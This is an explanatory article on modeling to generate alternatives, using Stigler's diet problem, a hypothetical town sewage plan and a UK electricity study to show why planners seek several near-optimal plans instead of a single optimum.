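# Modeling to Generate Alternatives: Planning When a Model Leaves Out Some Objectives

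## Optimization models and the cheapest diet

Modeling to generate alternatives (MGA) is a planning method that uses an optimization model to produce several different good plans instead of one best plan. An optimization model describes a planning problem in numbers so a computer can find the plan that does best on some measure, most often cost. Researchers at the University of Illinois developed MGA around 1980 for water and land-use planning, and energy planners now use it widely to compare mixes of power plants, networks and storage. The reasons for wanting more than one plan are easiest to see in a small model, such as the diet problem, which is one of the oldest.

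In 1945 the economist George Stigler asked how cheaply a moderately active man could be adequately fed. He had the 1939 retail prices of 77 foods and a list of nine daily minimums from the National Research Council: 3,000 calories, 70 grams of protein, 0.8 grams of calcium, 12 milligrams of iron, and set amounts of vitamin A, thiamine, riboflavin, niacin and vitamin C. The problem is to find the amounts of the 77 foods that meet all nine minimums for the least money.

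The decision variables are the quantities that the model leaves open, here the amounts of the 77 foods. The modeled objective is the number to minimize or maximize, in this case the total cost. A constraint is a condition that every acceptable plan must meet. For instance, the day's food must supply at least 3,000 calories, and the amount of cabbage can't be negative. A feasible plan gives every decision variable a value and satisfies every constraint. The optimum is the feasible plan with the best value of the modeled objective.

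### The diet as a linear program

When the objective and the constraints are all weighted sums of the decision variables, the problem is a linear program. Stigler's has this form:

> minimize c·x subject to Ax ≥ b and x ≥ 0

Here x is the list of the 77 amounts and c is the list of their unit costs, so c·x (each amount times its unit cost, added up) is the cost of the diet. A is a table with nine rows and 77 columns that holds the quantity of each nutrient in one unit of each food. The list b holds the nine nutrient minimums.

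Willis and Petraglia (1987) wrote out the whole program in *Modeling to Generate Alternatives*, a paper that introduced MGA to agricultural economists. They measured each food by the money spent on it, so every entry of c is 1 and every entry of A is a quantity of nutrient per dollar. In 1939 a dollar bought 44,700 calories of wheat flour, 11,600 of macaroni or 2,900 of sirloin steak. The calorie constraint, in thousands of calories, is therefore 44.7x₁ + 11.6x₂ + … ≥ 3, with a term for each of the 77 foods.

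Linearity is the assumption that doubling the amount of spinach doubles both its cost and the vitamin A it supplies, however much spinach is already in the diet. The form of the model is not specific to food, and Wallingford and Masters (2025) note that Stigler saw the least-cost diet as one case of a much larger class of problems. Much the same algebra describes an energy model, with power stations in place of foods and hourly electricity demand in place of nutrients.

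Stigler had no general way to solve the problem. Conversable Economist's *When George Dantzig Optimized His Personal Diet Problem* (2025) quotes the 1945 paper's remark that there did not appear to be "any direct method" of solving it. Stigler instead combined foods into composites, eliminated any food that was worse than some composite in every respect, and experimented with the remaining foods, of which there were about nine. The resulting diet cost $39.93 a year.

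Two years later the mathematician George Dantzig had a direct method, the simplex method, and needed a test for it. As Dantzig (1990), in *The Diet Problem*, recalled, nine clerks with desk calculators spent about 120 man-days on Stigler's data and arrived at $39.69. Stigler had missed the optimum by 24 cents a year. Willis and Petraglia give both diets by the day, at 1939 prices:

| Food | Stigler's diet (ounces a day) | Optimum (ounces a day) |
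|---|---|---|
| Wheat flour | 16.2 | 13.3 |
| Evaporated milk | 2.3 | none |
| Beef liver | none | 0.1 |
| Cabbage | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Spinach | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Dried navy beans | 12.5 | 16.5 |
| **Cost a day** | **10.93 cents** | **10.86 cents** |

### Why the optimum uses so few foods

The cheapest diet contains only five of the 77 foods. The 1939 prices determine which foods appear, but the list is short because of the geometry of linear programs.

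Suppose that the shops sell only potatoes and dried navy beans, and that the only requirements are 3,000 calories and 75 milligrams of vitamin C. Every possible diet is then a point on a graph, with money spent on potatoes along one axis and money spent on beans along the other. Each requirement is a straight line on the graph, with the diets that meet it on one side. On Stigler's figures beans contain no vitamin C, so the buyer must spend at least about 3 cents on potatoes to meet the vitamin requirement. The calorie line slants because both foods supply calories. The two lines and the axes bound a feasible region with two corners. One corner is a diet of potatoes and beans at 12.5 cents a day, and the other is a diet of potatoes alone at 21 cents. Along the edge between them, each cent less spent on beans requires 1.9 cents more on potatoes. That rate is constant, so the cost rises steadily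 from the first corner to the second, and no diet between them is cheaper than the first.

The argument carries over to 77 dimensions. A diet is not at a corner if some straight line runs through it along which one can move a little in both directions without breaking a constraint. Suppose a cheapest diet is like this. Cost changes at a constant rate along the line, so it must stay the same, because otherwise it would fall in one direction and the diet would not be the cheapest. One can therefore move along the line at no extra cost until a constraint blocks the way, which must happen in at least one direction because no amount can drop below zero. Repeating this step leads to a corner that costs the same as the starting diet. So if a linear program of this kind has an optimum, it has one at a corner.

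The limit of nine foods follows from counting constraints. On a flat sheet, a corner is a point where two lines cross, and in 77 dimensions it is a point where 77 constraints hold exactly. Stigler's problem has 86 constraints: nine nutrient minimums and 77 conditions that the amount of a food not be negative. Even if all nine minimums hold exactly, 68 of the non-negativity conditions must too. Each of those sets the amount of one food to zero, so the diet contains at most nine foods.

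Google's programming tutorial *The Stigler Diet Problem* uses the same data and finds a diet that costs $39.66 a year. Five nutrients (calories, calcium, vitamin A, riboflavin and vitamin C) are exactly at their minimums and 72 foods are at zero, for a total of 77, the number of foods in the data. The other four nutrients exceed their minimums, some by a lot. The diet supplies 147 grams of protein when the minimum is 70, and 60 milligrams of iron when the minimum is 12. Bassi (1976) found the same pattern with 117 foods, 16 requirements and prices from July 1975. The cheapest diet had seven foods and met seven requirements at exactly 100 percent.

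Adding more foods to choose from would therefore not guarantee a more varied diet. With nine requirements, a supermarket stocking 10,000 foods would still have a cheapest diet of nine foods or fewer.

The simplex method is fast because it searches only corners. It moves from one corner to a neighboring one that costs no more, and stops when no neighbor is cheaper. Google's solver needed 14 steps, although there are about 460 billion ways to pick 77 of the 86 constraints. Many of these picks correspond to no feasible diet.

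An optimal diet can contain more than nine foods only if two corners tie for the lowest cost. Any mixture of the two diets is then also optimal, and a mixture can contain more foods than either. Willis and Petraglia found that the optimum for Stigler's data is unique, but that other solutions come within 0.1 percent of its cost.

### What the model leaves out

Few people would choose to live on flour, beans, cabbage, spinach and a little liver. The calculation is still correct, and readers can check it without relying on the computer's answer.

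Pricing the nutrients shows that no cheaper combination of the listed foods meets the nine minimums. The prices are 0.88 cents per thousand calories, 3.17 cents per gram of calcium, 0.04 cents per thousand units of vitamin A, 1.64 cents per milligram of riboflavin, 0.0144 cents per milligram of vitamin C, and nothing for the other four. At these prices, a dollar spent on any of the five foods in the optimal diet buys exactly a dollar's worth of nutrients, and a dollar spent on any other food on the list buys less. Evaporated milk comes closest, at 96 cents' worth, while sirloin steak provides about 8 cents' worth. The nine minimums together are worth exactly what the optimal diet costs, so a cheaper diet that met them would have to provide nutrients worth more than it cost, and no food on the list does that.

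The diet is therefore the right answer to the problem as Stigler wrote it down, but it makes poor meals because c, A and b leave out taste, variety and whether anyone would be willing to eat it. These are omitted objectives ("unmodeled objectives" in the literature), goals that matter to the people affected but are not in the model.

Stigler acknowledged the omission. The low-cost diets that professional dieticians recommended at the time cost two or three times as much as his, and he attributed the difference to palatability, variety and the prestige of certain foods. In the 1945 paper, he treated the cost of bare nutrition as worth knowing separately, and added that "no one recommends these diets for anyone, let alone everyone."

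Dantzig later ran into both problems, a faulty number and a missing goal, when planning his own diet. In the early 1950s a doctor told him to lose weight, so he set up a linear program with over 500 foods and a limit of 1,500 calories a day. The new objective was to feel as full as possible, measured by the weight of the food minus its water. The first solution included 500 gallons of vinegar because the data source wrongly listed vinegar as containing no water. The second included 200 bouillon cubes a day because the nutritional requirements set no limit on salt. The doctor explained that they didn't need one because most people have enough sense not to eat too much salt. Dantzig capped the cubes at three. The next solution contained two pounds of bran, and after he capped bran, the one after that contained two pounds of blackstrap molasses, which has similar nutrients.

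The episode ended when Dantzig's wife, Anne, who had been reading each day's menu, made up her own diet from the ideas she liked. Dantzig lost 22 pounds on it.

Capping one food after another is a slow way to add taste to a model. Locks (1980), in *The "Stigler Gap"*, tried a systematic approach with 392 foods at the January 1976 prices of supermarkets in Stillwater, Oklahoma. The first model limited each food to 90 servings a month, one per meal, and its only other constraints were nutritional. Its cheapest diet had 20 foods, cost 51.8 cents a day and included both white and brown sugar at every meal. A second model added rules for palatability: a minimum number of meals between servings of the same food, at least 60 servings a month of meat, poultry or fish, no more than four candy bars, tartar sauce with every serving of fish. Its cheapest diet had 68 foods and cost $1.15 a day.

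The second diet is plainly better food, and two nutritional consultants thought it relatively good. But somebody had to supply a separation figure for each of the 392 foods, and the diet is only as sensible as those figures and the other rules. One rule required at least 120 servings of bread and cereal a month. Combined with the others, it forced exactly 120, which Locks conceded might be unreasonable. The approach works to the extent that people can state their tastes as numbers in advance, and it still produces only one diet.

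Leaving taste out can also defeat the goals in the model. Willis and Petraglia point to kitchens that feed schools, prisons and armies. If the people they feed throw away much of a monotonous meal, they do not get its full nutrients, and what they eat falls short of the minimums set in the model.

### Decision space

Stigler's diet costs 0.07 cents a day more than the optimum, or roughly 25 cents a year. An analyst who looks only at cost would call them the same diet for most purposes, but the difference in foods would matter to someone who had to eat one of them.

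The analyst compares the diets in the space of objective values, which has one axis for each modeled objective. The diet problem has only one objective, so this space is a line marked in cents, and the two diets are very close together on it. The eater compares them in decision space, which has one axis for each decision variable, in this case the 77 foods. The diets are some distance apart there, since turning Stigler's diet into the optimum means removing about five ounces of flour and milk and adding about four ounces of beans and a little liver. A vegetarian who drinks milk could live on Stigler's diet but would refuse the optimum, while someone who eats meat but cannot digest milk could live on the optimum but not on Stigler's diet.

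How well a plan meets the omitted objectives depends on what it contains, such as the milk or liver in a diet, and its cost is a very poor guide to that. Plans with nearly the same cost may therefore differ greatly for the people who have to live with them, and Willis and Petraglia found that the range of such diets widens as the buyer accepts a higher price. MGA limits how much more than the optimum a plan may cost, then searches within that limit for a few feasible plans that are as far apart as possible in decision space. People then choose among those plans based on whatever the model leaves out.

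## Why the best plan may be one the model rejects

The case for considering plans other than the optimum comes from public planning, where different people may pay for a project, use it and live beside it. E. Downey Brill, a civil engineer at the University of Illinois, argued in *The Use of Optimization Models in Public-Sector Planning* (1979) that analysts had often built their models on the optimistic assumption that these would yield "the answer," and that such models were frequently not very useful. Brill argued that planners would do better to use them to generate alternatives that people could examine, compare and improve.

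### Doubts about optimization in public decisions

Analysts first had to adapt optimization from business problems to public ones. A firm choosing sites for factories and warehouses can add construction and transport costs and minimize the total. A city choosing sites for schools or hospitals cannot do this, because nobody can say with confidence what the public's benefit is worth in money. According to Nakamura (1988), a Japanese review article on multiobjective programming in public-sector planning, Charles ReVelle, David Marks and Jon Liebman set out formulations in 1970 that turned stand-ins for public benefit, such as the number of facilities, into constraints. An analyst can tighten such a constraint step by step and see how the cost changes, which gives a trade-off between two goals. Nakamura reports that by the mid-1970s many researchers were working on multiobjective optimization,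 which handles several goals at once, for public facilities, water supply and transport.

The more realistic these models became, the harder they were to use. Nakamura gives the example of siting sewage treatment plants, which depends on sewer technology, land purchases, water quality at the outfall, how the plants will be run, the order of sewer construction, and who pays. A simple formulation ignores most of these factors, while a realistic one is hard to solve and has trade-offs too complicated to guide a decision.

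Some critics thought the difficulty was more fundamental. The planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber argued in 1973 that social planning problems are "wicked," meaning among other things that nobody can state one definitively, since the problem becomes clear only once someone has an answer to look at. Liebman (1976) argued similarly, in *Some Simple-Minded Observations on the Role of Optimization in Public Systems Decision-Making*, that formal optimization had not won wide acceptance in public decisions because the problems were often ill-defined, with fuzzy constraints and vague multiple objectives.

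Lewis Hopkins, of the landscape architecture and urban planning departments at Illinois, had been trying to produce many land-use plans. Chang, Brill and Hopkins (1981) recount in *Methods for Generating Alternative Solutions to Water Resources Planning Problems* that Hopkins generated plans at random in 1975, but random plans are seldom feasible when a problem has many constraints. In 1978, Brill and Nakamura instead had a computer list solutions to a regional wastewater problem. They got too many, and most were nearly alike. Brill's 1979 paper proposed Hop, Skip and Jump, an algorithm that searches directly for plans that differ. Shoou-Yuh Chang then tried this and other algorithms on land-use and solid-waste problems in a doctoral dissertation, *Methods for Generating Alternative Solutions to Environmental Planning Problems*. By 1981 the group was calling the approach modeling to generate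 alternatives.

The agricultural economist Quirino Paris was working on multiple optimal solutions at about the same time. *An Optimal Solution is Not Enough* (Viens, Skolfield and colleagues, 2025) credits Brill and Paris with originating the idea separately.

### The argument step by step

Brill's paper and the group's restatements over the next three years amount to four premises and a conclusion.

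| Step in the argument | Later section that tests it |
|---|---|
| 1. Public plans serve goals that no model fully captures. | What the method can and cannot do about omitted objectives |
| 2. Many plans score almost equally on the modeled goals. | How much extra cost to allow; What energy studies have found |
| 3. Some of these plans are much better than others on the omitted goals. | What energy studies have found |
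| 4. People can recognize a better plan when they see it. | Whether people choose better from a few different plans |
| Conclusion: a model should generate options. | How to find plans that differ; How much of the near-optimal set has been seen |

Chang and colleagues argue that models are incomplete because many public goals are qualitative and conflict with one another, and many constraints have no clear definition. According to a reader's summary of the 1979 paper, *Brill ED (1979) Use of Optimization Models in Public-Sector Planning* (2009), Brill criticized the models of the time for ignoring equity and income distribution, and preferred to keep the benefits and costs of public programs in their original units rather than convert them to a common one.

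Paris offered an economic reason for near-ties. As Willis and Petraglia explain, firms in a competitive industry make different mixes of products even when they have the same technology, because competition leaves all the products about equally profitable. A realistic model of such a firm should therefore have many optimal or nearly optimal product mixes. But Paris searched the published applications of linear programming and found none that reported whether the solution was the only optimum.

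Viens and colleagues use a triangle to show how much plans that nearly tie in a model can differ on a goal it omits. The points of the triangle are the feasible plans, and its corners are (1, 100), (100, 1) and (100, 100). The model maximizes the first coordinate, and the second represents the omitted goal. Every point on the edge between (100, 1) and (100, 100) is optimal, so a solver may return any of them, even though the second coordinate ranges from 1 to 100 along that edge. If the last corner moves slightly, to (99, 100), as it might with a new data source or cost estimate, the only optimum is (100, 1), where the omitted goal does as badly as it can. Choosing (99, 100) instead would lower the first coordinate by 1 percent and raise the second from 1 to 100.

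That example is contrived, and real models may not behave this way. Chang and colleagues warned that some problems have very few plans within the limits an analyst sets, and that others have many similar plans.

Plans that do almost equally well on the modeled goals but differ in other ways can suit people very differently, as Stigler's diet and the optimal diet would. In *Modeling to Generate Alternatives: The HSJ Approach*, Brill, Chang and Hopkins (1982) wrote cautiously that some of the plans "may be significantly better than others" on the omitted issues. They applied their algorithm to a land-use problem from a regional planning commission, and it found plans that did well on the modeled goals but had drastically different land-use patterns.

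The model cannot identify the better plans, so the argument depends on people doing so. Hopkins, Brill and Wong (1981), in *Generating Alternative Solutions for Dynamic Programming Models of Water Resources Problems*, reasoned that planners have implicit knowledge that they cannot put into a model, and that they can apply it only when they face plans that differ in ways this knowledge helps them judge. A resident might be unable to list everything that matters about a neighborhood, but could object at once on seeing a sewage works on a map of it.

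Chang and colleagues also claimed that unexpected plans may spark new ideas in planners whose thinking stays close to past experience. The reader who summarized Brill's paper in 2009 was unconvinced, thought a person would easily be as creative as a computer, and wanted to see a case study. Brill, Flach and colleagues had already published experimental evidence in *MGA* (1990) on the narrower question of whether people decide better when the plans in front of them differ.

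### A dominated plan that might be the best one

Suppose a town must treat its sewage. It could build one large treatment works on the riverfront (Plan A) or two smaller ones on old industrial land (Plan B). The town's model minimizes two objectives, cost and pollution.

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 100 | 105 |
| Pollution | 10 | 12 |
| Households displaced (not in the model) | 40 | 2 |

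A plan is dominated if another plan is at least as good on every modeled objective and better on at least one. A is cheaper and cleaner than B, so B is dominated, or "inferior" in the older papers. The plans that no other plan dominates make up the frontier, also called the noninferior or Pareto set.

Changing the relative importance of cost and pollution cannot make B better than A. If each unit of cost has weight w and each unit of pollution has weight v, A totals 100w + 10v and B totals 105w + 12v. B is worse by 5w + 2v, which is positive for any positive weights.

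Now suppose we also count the households each plan would displace. A displaces 40 and B displaces 2, so B is no longer dominated. B is the better plan if keeping 38 more households in their homes is worth an extra 5 units of cost and 2 units of pollution. Many towns would accept that trade, but they won't get to consider it if the analyst has already discarded B.

Brill's claim that the best plan may lie in the "inferior region" refers to plans like B. When the omitted goals are also counted, a dominated plan can be better overall than every plan on the model's frontier.

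Adding a goal almost never pushes a plan off the frontier. Suppose plan X is on the frontier for cost and pollution, and we add the goal of displacing fewer households. X leaves the frontier only if some plan Y is at least as good on all three goals and better on one of them. Y cannot be better on cost or pollution, because it would then have dominated X before we added the third goal. So Y must tie with X on both and displace fewer households. Apart from such exact ties, every plan on the model's frontier is also on the frontier of the full problem. Nakamura adds that most of the full frontier lies outside the model's.

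Most dominated plans are still not good choices. A plan C with a cost of 105, pollution of 12 and 45 displaced households looks identical to B in the model, but A dominates it whether or not displaced households are counted. *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* (2026) lists as one limit of MGA that the search provides no measure of how good the near-optimal plans are. Someone still has to examine B and C to tell them apart.

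### Wavy indifference functions

Brill's second objection to multiobjective methods applies even when the model includes every goal. Economists represent preferences with indifference curves, each of which joins outcomes that a person considers equally good. The textbook curves bend smoothly in one direction, so a frontier of the usual shape has only one point that is better than the points on either side. A planner can find that point in small steps, asking at each plan whether to accept a little more cost for a little less pollution, or the opposite, and stopping when the answer to both is no.

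Brill argued that indifference functions in public planning are wavy. A wavy curve can touch the frontier in several places. Each of these is a local optimum, a plan that is better than the plans near it, though a more distant plan may be better.

Suppose the invented town's frontier runs from plan A through three cleaner, more expensive plans. The council counts each unit of pollution as 5 units of cost. It would also pay 40 for a river clean enough to swim in, which requires pollution of 7 or less.

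| Plan on the frontier | Cost | Pollution | Cost + 5 × pollution, less 40 if people can swim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 10 | 150 |
| Cleaner | 110 | 9 | 155 |
| Cleaner still | 120 | 8 | 160 |
| Swimmable river | 130 | 7 | 125 |

At A, the council would refuse to pay 10 more to cut pollution by one unit, so a planner who moves in small steps would stop at A. The plan that makes the river swimmable is the best by a wide margin, but the council would have to move through two worse plans to reach it.

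Nakamura argues that preferences in public decisions are likely to be irregular because officials have to represent the wishes of a group, and their preferences shift over time with new information and political judgment. According to Nakamura, the objection came from strong doubt about one method, the surrogate worth trade-off method of Yacov Haimes and Warren Hall, which works out a decision-maker's preferences while searching the frontier.

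Stepwise methods are vulnerable to this problem, but a planner who shows the council all four plans at once avoids it. Wavy preferences are therefore a weaker argument against methods that compute the entire frontier. However, Chang and colleagues note that computing the whole frontier may be impractical with many more than two objectives.

### How MGA differs from related methods

An MGA search in the town could start from plan A, allow cost to rise by up to 10 percent and pollution by up to 20 percent, and look within those limits for plans that build different things. B costs 5 percent more than A and pollutes 20 percent more, so it is just within the limits. The search would have missed it if the town had allowed only 10 percent more pollution. B also has a good chance of being found because its two works on industrial land have little in common with A's one on the riverfront. The search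 has no data on households, but people notice them when they compare the two maps.

**Multiobjective optimization** computes the frontier between cost and pollution and drops B because A dominates it. Chang and colleagues observe that many of the plans along a frontier hardly differ from one another. Ralph Steuer filtered frontiers for dissimilar plans in 1976, but he compared only their scores on the objectives, so two plans that scored alike but called for building different things would have counted as the same. Viens and colleagues suggest that multiobjective methods are enough if the analyst knows the second goal when solving the problem and can write it into a model. They reserve generating alternatives for goals that are unknown in advance or impossible to write down, such as how a public utility commission will rank the plans.

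**Sensitivity analysis** changes a model's inputs, such as the price of land, to see how much the results depend on them. If A cost 4 units more than estimated, it would still be cheaper and cleaner than B. B would stop being dominated only if A's cost rose by more than 5. The town would conclude that A is a safe choice, which is true for cost and pollution, but the analysis doesn't cover the effect on the 40 households. Sensitivity analysis still has some overlap with MGA. Bergup, Finke and colleagues (2026) note in *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives* that a diverse set of near-optimal plans can approximate the effect of changing the cost figures.

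Finding the **kth-best solution** is the most closely related method. Bellman and Kalaba (1960), in *On kth best policies*, showed how to find the best, second-best, third-best and further solutions to problems that consist of a series of decisions. Hopkins and colleagues explain the procedure for the shortest path through a network. The analyst finds the shortest path, then forbids each of its links in turn and solves the problem again each time. The shortest of the new paths is the second best, and repeating the process on that path leads to the third. Bellman and Kalaba wanted the list for a reason similar to Brill's, suggesting that a lower-ranked solution might suit the real physical problem better than the top one because the model was only an approximation.

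But a kth-best solution needs to differ from each earlier one in only one decision. Suppose plan A involves ten minor choices, such as which side of a street a sewer runs along, and switching any one of them adds 0.3 to the cost. The ten choices combine into 1,024 versions of plan A, and the most expensive costs 103. All of them rank ahead of plan B, which costs 105, and all displace the same 40 households.

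Hopkins and colleagues explain that the kth-best method minimizes cost while requiring at least one new decision, whereas MGA makes the plans as different as possible while keeping the cost acceptable. They also considered using the kth-best method to find more distinct plans by forbidding several links at once, but found this very inefficient for the amounts of difference that MGA needs. A path of 20 links has 184,756 possible sets of ten links to forbid, and each set is a separate problem to solve.

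### Why not add the missing objective?

In this case, the town should have included displaced households in the model. They are easy to count, few people would dispute that displacement is bad, and B is on the frontier when displacement is added as a third objective. Chang and colleagues agree that if planners discover an omitted objective and can quantify it, they may be able to add it to the model and generate alternatives again. They also say that MGA does not apply to problems that a model can define clearly, and that they did not intend it to replace multiobjective methods or sensitivity analysis.

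However, the objection depends on somebody having thought of the households before seeing B. If every plan under discussion used the riverfront, displacement might have looked like an unavoidable consequence of building a sewage works, and nobody would have listed it as something to minimize. It becomes an objective when people see a plan that avoids it. Dantzig's limit on bouillon cubes came about in a similar way.

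Other goals never reach the analyst because decision-makers do not reveal them, as Brill, Chang and Hopkins mention. For example, an official may be unwilling to say in public that a plan has to spare a certain district. The analyst cannot add that goal to the model, but the official can still choose a plan that meets it.

Other goals are easy to name but hard to measure. According to Nakamura, American federal guidance on water projects told planners to consider national economic development, environmental quality, regional development and social well-being. An analyst cannot maximize social well-being until someone decides how to measure it. Even a fairly definite goal, like a cleaner river, breaks down into narrower ones, such as the share of homes connected to sewers and the share of industrial water that factories reuse.

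Even when everyone in the town accepts that plan A displaces 40 households, tenants and owners may disagree about whether compensation makes up for it. An analyst who gives displacement a fixed weight takes a side in that disagreement. A multiobjective model can show the trade-offs without fixing a weight, but only among the goals it already includes.

There is also no natural point at which to stop adding objectives. Once households are in the model, a dominated plan may be the only one that keeps the works away from a school, so another objective has to be added. Each new objective can add plans to the frontier and almost never removes any, so a model with a long list of objectives reflects more of what matters but rules out fewer plans, which makes it less helpful to someone who has to choose.

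Bergup and colleagues think analysts should still ask about goals first. They argue that searching near the optimum does not ensure that the plans reflect what the people involved care about, because the analyst's choices determine how the plans differ. In the town, a search that measured difference by pipe diameter could return dozens of plans that all put the works on the riverfront.

They tested their approach on the energy supply of Ruhr University Bochum in Germany, which uses about as much energy as 12,000 households. Eleven stakeholders from different parts of the institution described their objectives in structured interviews. The researchers used these objectives to steer the search, generated 691 alternatives, and evaluated them against the stakeholders' preferences. This is a good answer to the problem of the pipes. It also makes the missing-objective reply stronger than it was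 in 1979, because it includes the goals people can state and still searches for different plans. But interviews cannot collect a goal nobody has thought of yet, so at least some of the plans should also differ in ways no one asked for.

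## How much extra cost to allow

Before an MGA search can start, analysts must set a cost allowance ("slack" in the literature), the amount by which a plan may exceed the least cost. They usually express it as a percentage, the form used in *Modelling to Generate Alternatives (MGA)*, the guide for the widely used energy planning package PyPSA.

The allowance determines the near-optimal set, which contains every feasible plan whose cost is within the limit. Hajikazemi and Steinke (2026), in *G-ORACLE*, define this set for linear energy models, and their definition carries over to the diet problem:

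> all x with Ax ≥ b, x ≥ 0 and c·x ≤ (1 + ε)C*

Here C* is the least cost and ε is the allowance as a fraction, so 10 percent is 0.10. The first two conditions are the original constraints. The third turns cost into a constraint, so the search can optimize something else. If ε is zero, the set contains only the optimum and any plans that tie with it. Raising ε can add plans but never removes any. A model with several objectives needs an allowance for each, such as the town's 10 percent for cost and 20 percent for pollution.

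In the diet of potatoes and beans, the optimum costs 12.5 cents, about 3 for potatoes and 9.5 for beans. Allowing 10 percent more raises the limit to 13.75 cents, and the near-optimal set is a small triangle on the graph. One corner is the optimum. At the second, the buyer spends 5.65 cents on potatoes and 8.1 on beans. The third is the optimum plus 1.25 cents' worth of unneeded beans. Near-optimal plans can therefore be merely wasteful, so a search has to look for plans that are different as well as affordable.

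### Mixing near-optimal plans

In a linear model, any mix of two near-optimal plans is also near-optimal. Take two such plans, x and y, and combine a share λ of the first with a share 1 − λ of the second. The mix meets the requirements and stays within the cost limit:

> A(λx + (1 − λ)y) = λAx + (1 − λ)Ay ≥ λb + (1 − λ)b = b
>
> c·(λx + (1 − λ)y) = λ(c·x) + (1 − λ)(c·y) ≤ (1 + ε)C*

No amount in the mix is negative, because none is negative in x or y. Mathematicians call a set convex if it contains every such mix of any two of its members. Two groups who prefer different alternatives can therefore settle on any mix of the two, and the result will still satisfy the model's constraints.

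The people affected may not accept a mix of two plans. For example, a half-and-half mix of Stigler's diet and the optimum contains both milk and liver, so neither the vegetarian nor the person who cannot digest milk could eat it.

Mixing also fails when the model contains yes-or-no decisions. The town either builds on the riverfront or does not, and the average of plans A and B would be half a decision to build at each site. The town could build half-size works at all the sites, but some costs don't shrink with the size of the works. If 40 of plan A's cost of 100 and 50 of plan B's cost of 105 go on land and access roads, half of A costs 70 and half of B costs 77.5. Together they cost 147.5, far above a limit of 110.

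When a model includes yes-or-no decisions, the near-optimal set can consist of scattered points. Viens and colleagues point out that it may contain only the optimum, even when some extra cost is allowed. This cannot happen in a linear model with more than one feasible plan, because a small enough step from the optimum toward another feasible plan stays within the cost limit.

### What extra money buys in the diet problem

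Willis and Petraglia tried five allowances on Stigler's data. For each one, they looked for the diet that spent as little as possible on the five foods in the optimal diet.

| Allowance | Cost a day (cents) | Spent on the optimum's five foods (cents) | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.86 | 10.86 | |
| 2% | 11.07 | 9.30 | Evaporated milk and lard replace liver |
| 5% | 11.40 | about 7.9 | More milk, and about a third of the beans |
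| 10% | 11.90 | 5.92 | Corn meal comes in, and navy beans disappear |
| 20% | 13.00 | about 3.4 | Potatoes, sweet potatoes and lima beans come in, and only flour remains of the original five |
| 40% | 15.20 | 0 | Peanut butter comes in, and no original food remains |

Removing the original foods adds the least cost near the optimum. The 2 percent allowance adds 0.21 cents to the cost and removes 1.56 cents' worth of those foods, which is about 0.13 cents for each cent's worth removed. Between the 20 and 40 percent allowances, each additional cent's worth removed adds about 0.65 cents.

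This pattern arises because diets can be mixed. A half-and-half mix of the 20 percent and 40 percent diets costs 30 percent more than the optimum and contains half as much of the original foods as the 20 percent diet. The best diet at 30 percent must contain no more of those foods than the mix does. The same argument applies to any two allowances, so in a linear model each additional percent removes no more of the original foods than the one before.

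Willis and Petraglia considered an allowance of 0.1 percent needlessly strict, because it would produce little variety, and thought that buyers might not accept 40 percent. They then generated six alternatives at 2 percent and six at 10 percent, each time trying to avoid the foods in all the earlier diets. By the sixth diet, 95 percent of the money went on foods that had already appeared at the 2 percent allowance, compared with 82 percent at the 10 percent allowance.

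Willis and Petraglia count 17 foods in a menu that mixes the optimum with the six alternatives at 10 percent, whereas a single cheapest diet can include at most nine. One way to mix them is to eat a different one of the seven diets each day. That costs about 82 cents a week, compared with 76 for the optimum and a cost limit of 83.

All six alternatives cost the full 11.90 cents, because the search minimized spending on familiar foods and only required total cost to stay within the limit. A buyer who likes one of these diets for its cheese may not need to pay that much. The analyst can require the same amount of cheese, minimize cost again and see how much the cheese alone adds.

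### What the limit assumes about the chooser

A sensible person chooses an alternative over the optimum only if its advantages on the omitted objectives are worth at least the extra cost. If the alternative costs 11.90 cents a day, its better taste or greater variety must be worth at least the extra 1.04 cents. By setting the allowance at 10 percent, the analyst assumes that no omitted benefit is worth more than a 10 percent increase in cost. Bergup and colleagues call this assumption a "maximum acceptable cost level."

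Decision-makers never see plans that exceed the cost limit, however good those plans are. With an allowance of 4 percent, the town's search would miss plan B, which costs 5 percent more than A, and the council would not know that it had ruled out an option.

A generous allowance has a less serious drawback. A search for different plans tends to find ones that cost as much as the limit allows, so the council might receive only plans that are too expensive. But the council can see the price of each plan and reject it, whereas it can't consider plans that a low limit excluded from the search. That is a reason to set the limit somewhat above what people expect to pay, provided the analyst also shows them some cheaper plans.

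### A real power system compared with the cheapest one

One way to choose an allowance is to measure how far real decisions depart from the cheapest plan. Trutnevyte (2016), in *Does cost optimization approximate the real-world energy transition?*, measured this for the United Kingdom's electricity system from 1990 to 2014. The data are British, although Hajikazemi and Steinke describe the case as Swiss.

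Trutnevyte used D-EXPANSE, a model of power plants, electricity imports and pumped storage, to find the cheapest way of meeting the demand that actually occurred. The model worked in five-year steps, with historical fuel and construction costs where Trutnevyte could find them. Trutnevyte then used the same cost figures to price what the country had built, so any difference in cost comes from different choices.

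The result depends on the discount rate, which determines how much less a future cost counts than a present one. At 3.5 percent, the rate in more recent British policy appraisals, the real system cost 16 percent more than the cheapest one over the whole period. At 8 percent, the rate in British energy models of the 1990s, it cost 12 percent more. Trutnevyte repeated each comparison 500 times with randomly varied costs, demand and technology data. The extra cost ranged from 13 to 23 percent at the lower discount rate and from 9 to 17 percent at the higher one, so errors in those inputs are unlikely to explain the extra cost.

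Some of the excess came from goals that the model omitted. In the early 1990s, British companies rushed to build gas-fired plants, while the cheapest plan had more coal and nuclear power. The regulator wanted new companies to enter the coal-dominated market, and let regional suppliers pass the cost of gas power on to customers despite evidence that the new plants could cost more than those they replaced. After 2005, climate policy led to more renewable power, which the cheapest plan did not include.

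Hindsight accounts for another part of the extra cost. D-EXPANSE used data from the whole period, including the rise in gas prices after 2000 and the fall in demand after 2008, which nobody planning a power station in 1990 could have known about. The 9 to 23 percent therefore combines what the country spent on other goals with what it spent because planners could not foresee such changes, and the study does not separate the two.

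The study is a good argument against using a very small allowance to explore what might happen, because a 2 percent limit would have excluded the path Britain took. The study is weaker evidence about what people should be willing to pay, since the excess cost includes mistakes as well as deliberate choices. It also covers only one country's electricity sector during privatization, and the model left out the transmission grid.

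Trutnevyte also generated 500 near-optimal paths and concluded that such paths can encompass the real one. But the cost limits for these paths, 23 and 17 percent, were the largest deviations from the random runs, so the real path's cost was bound to fall within them.

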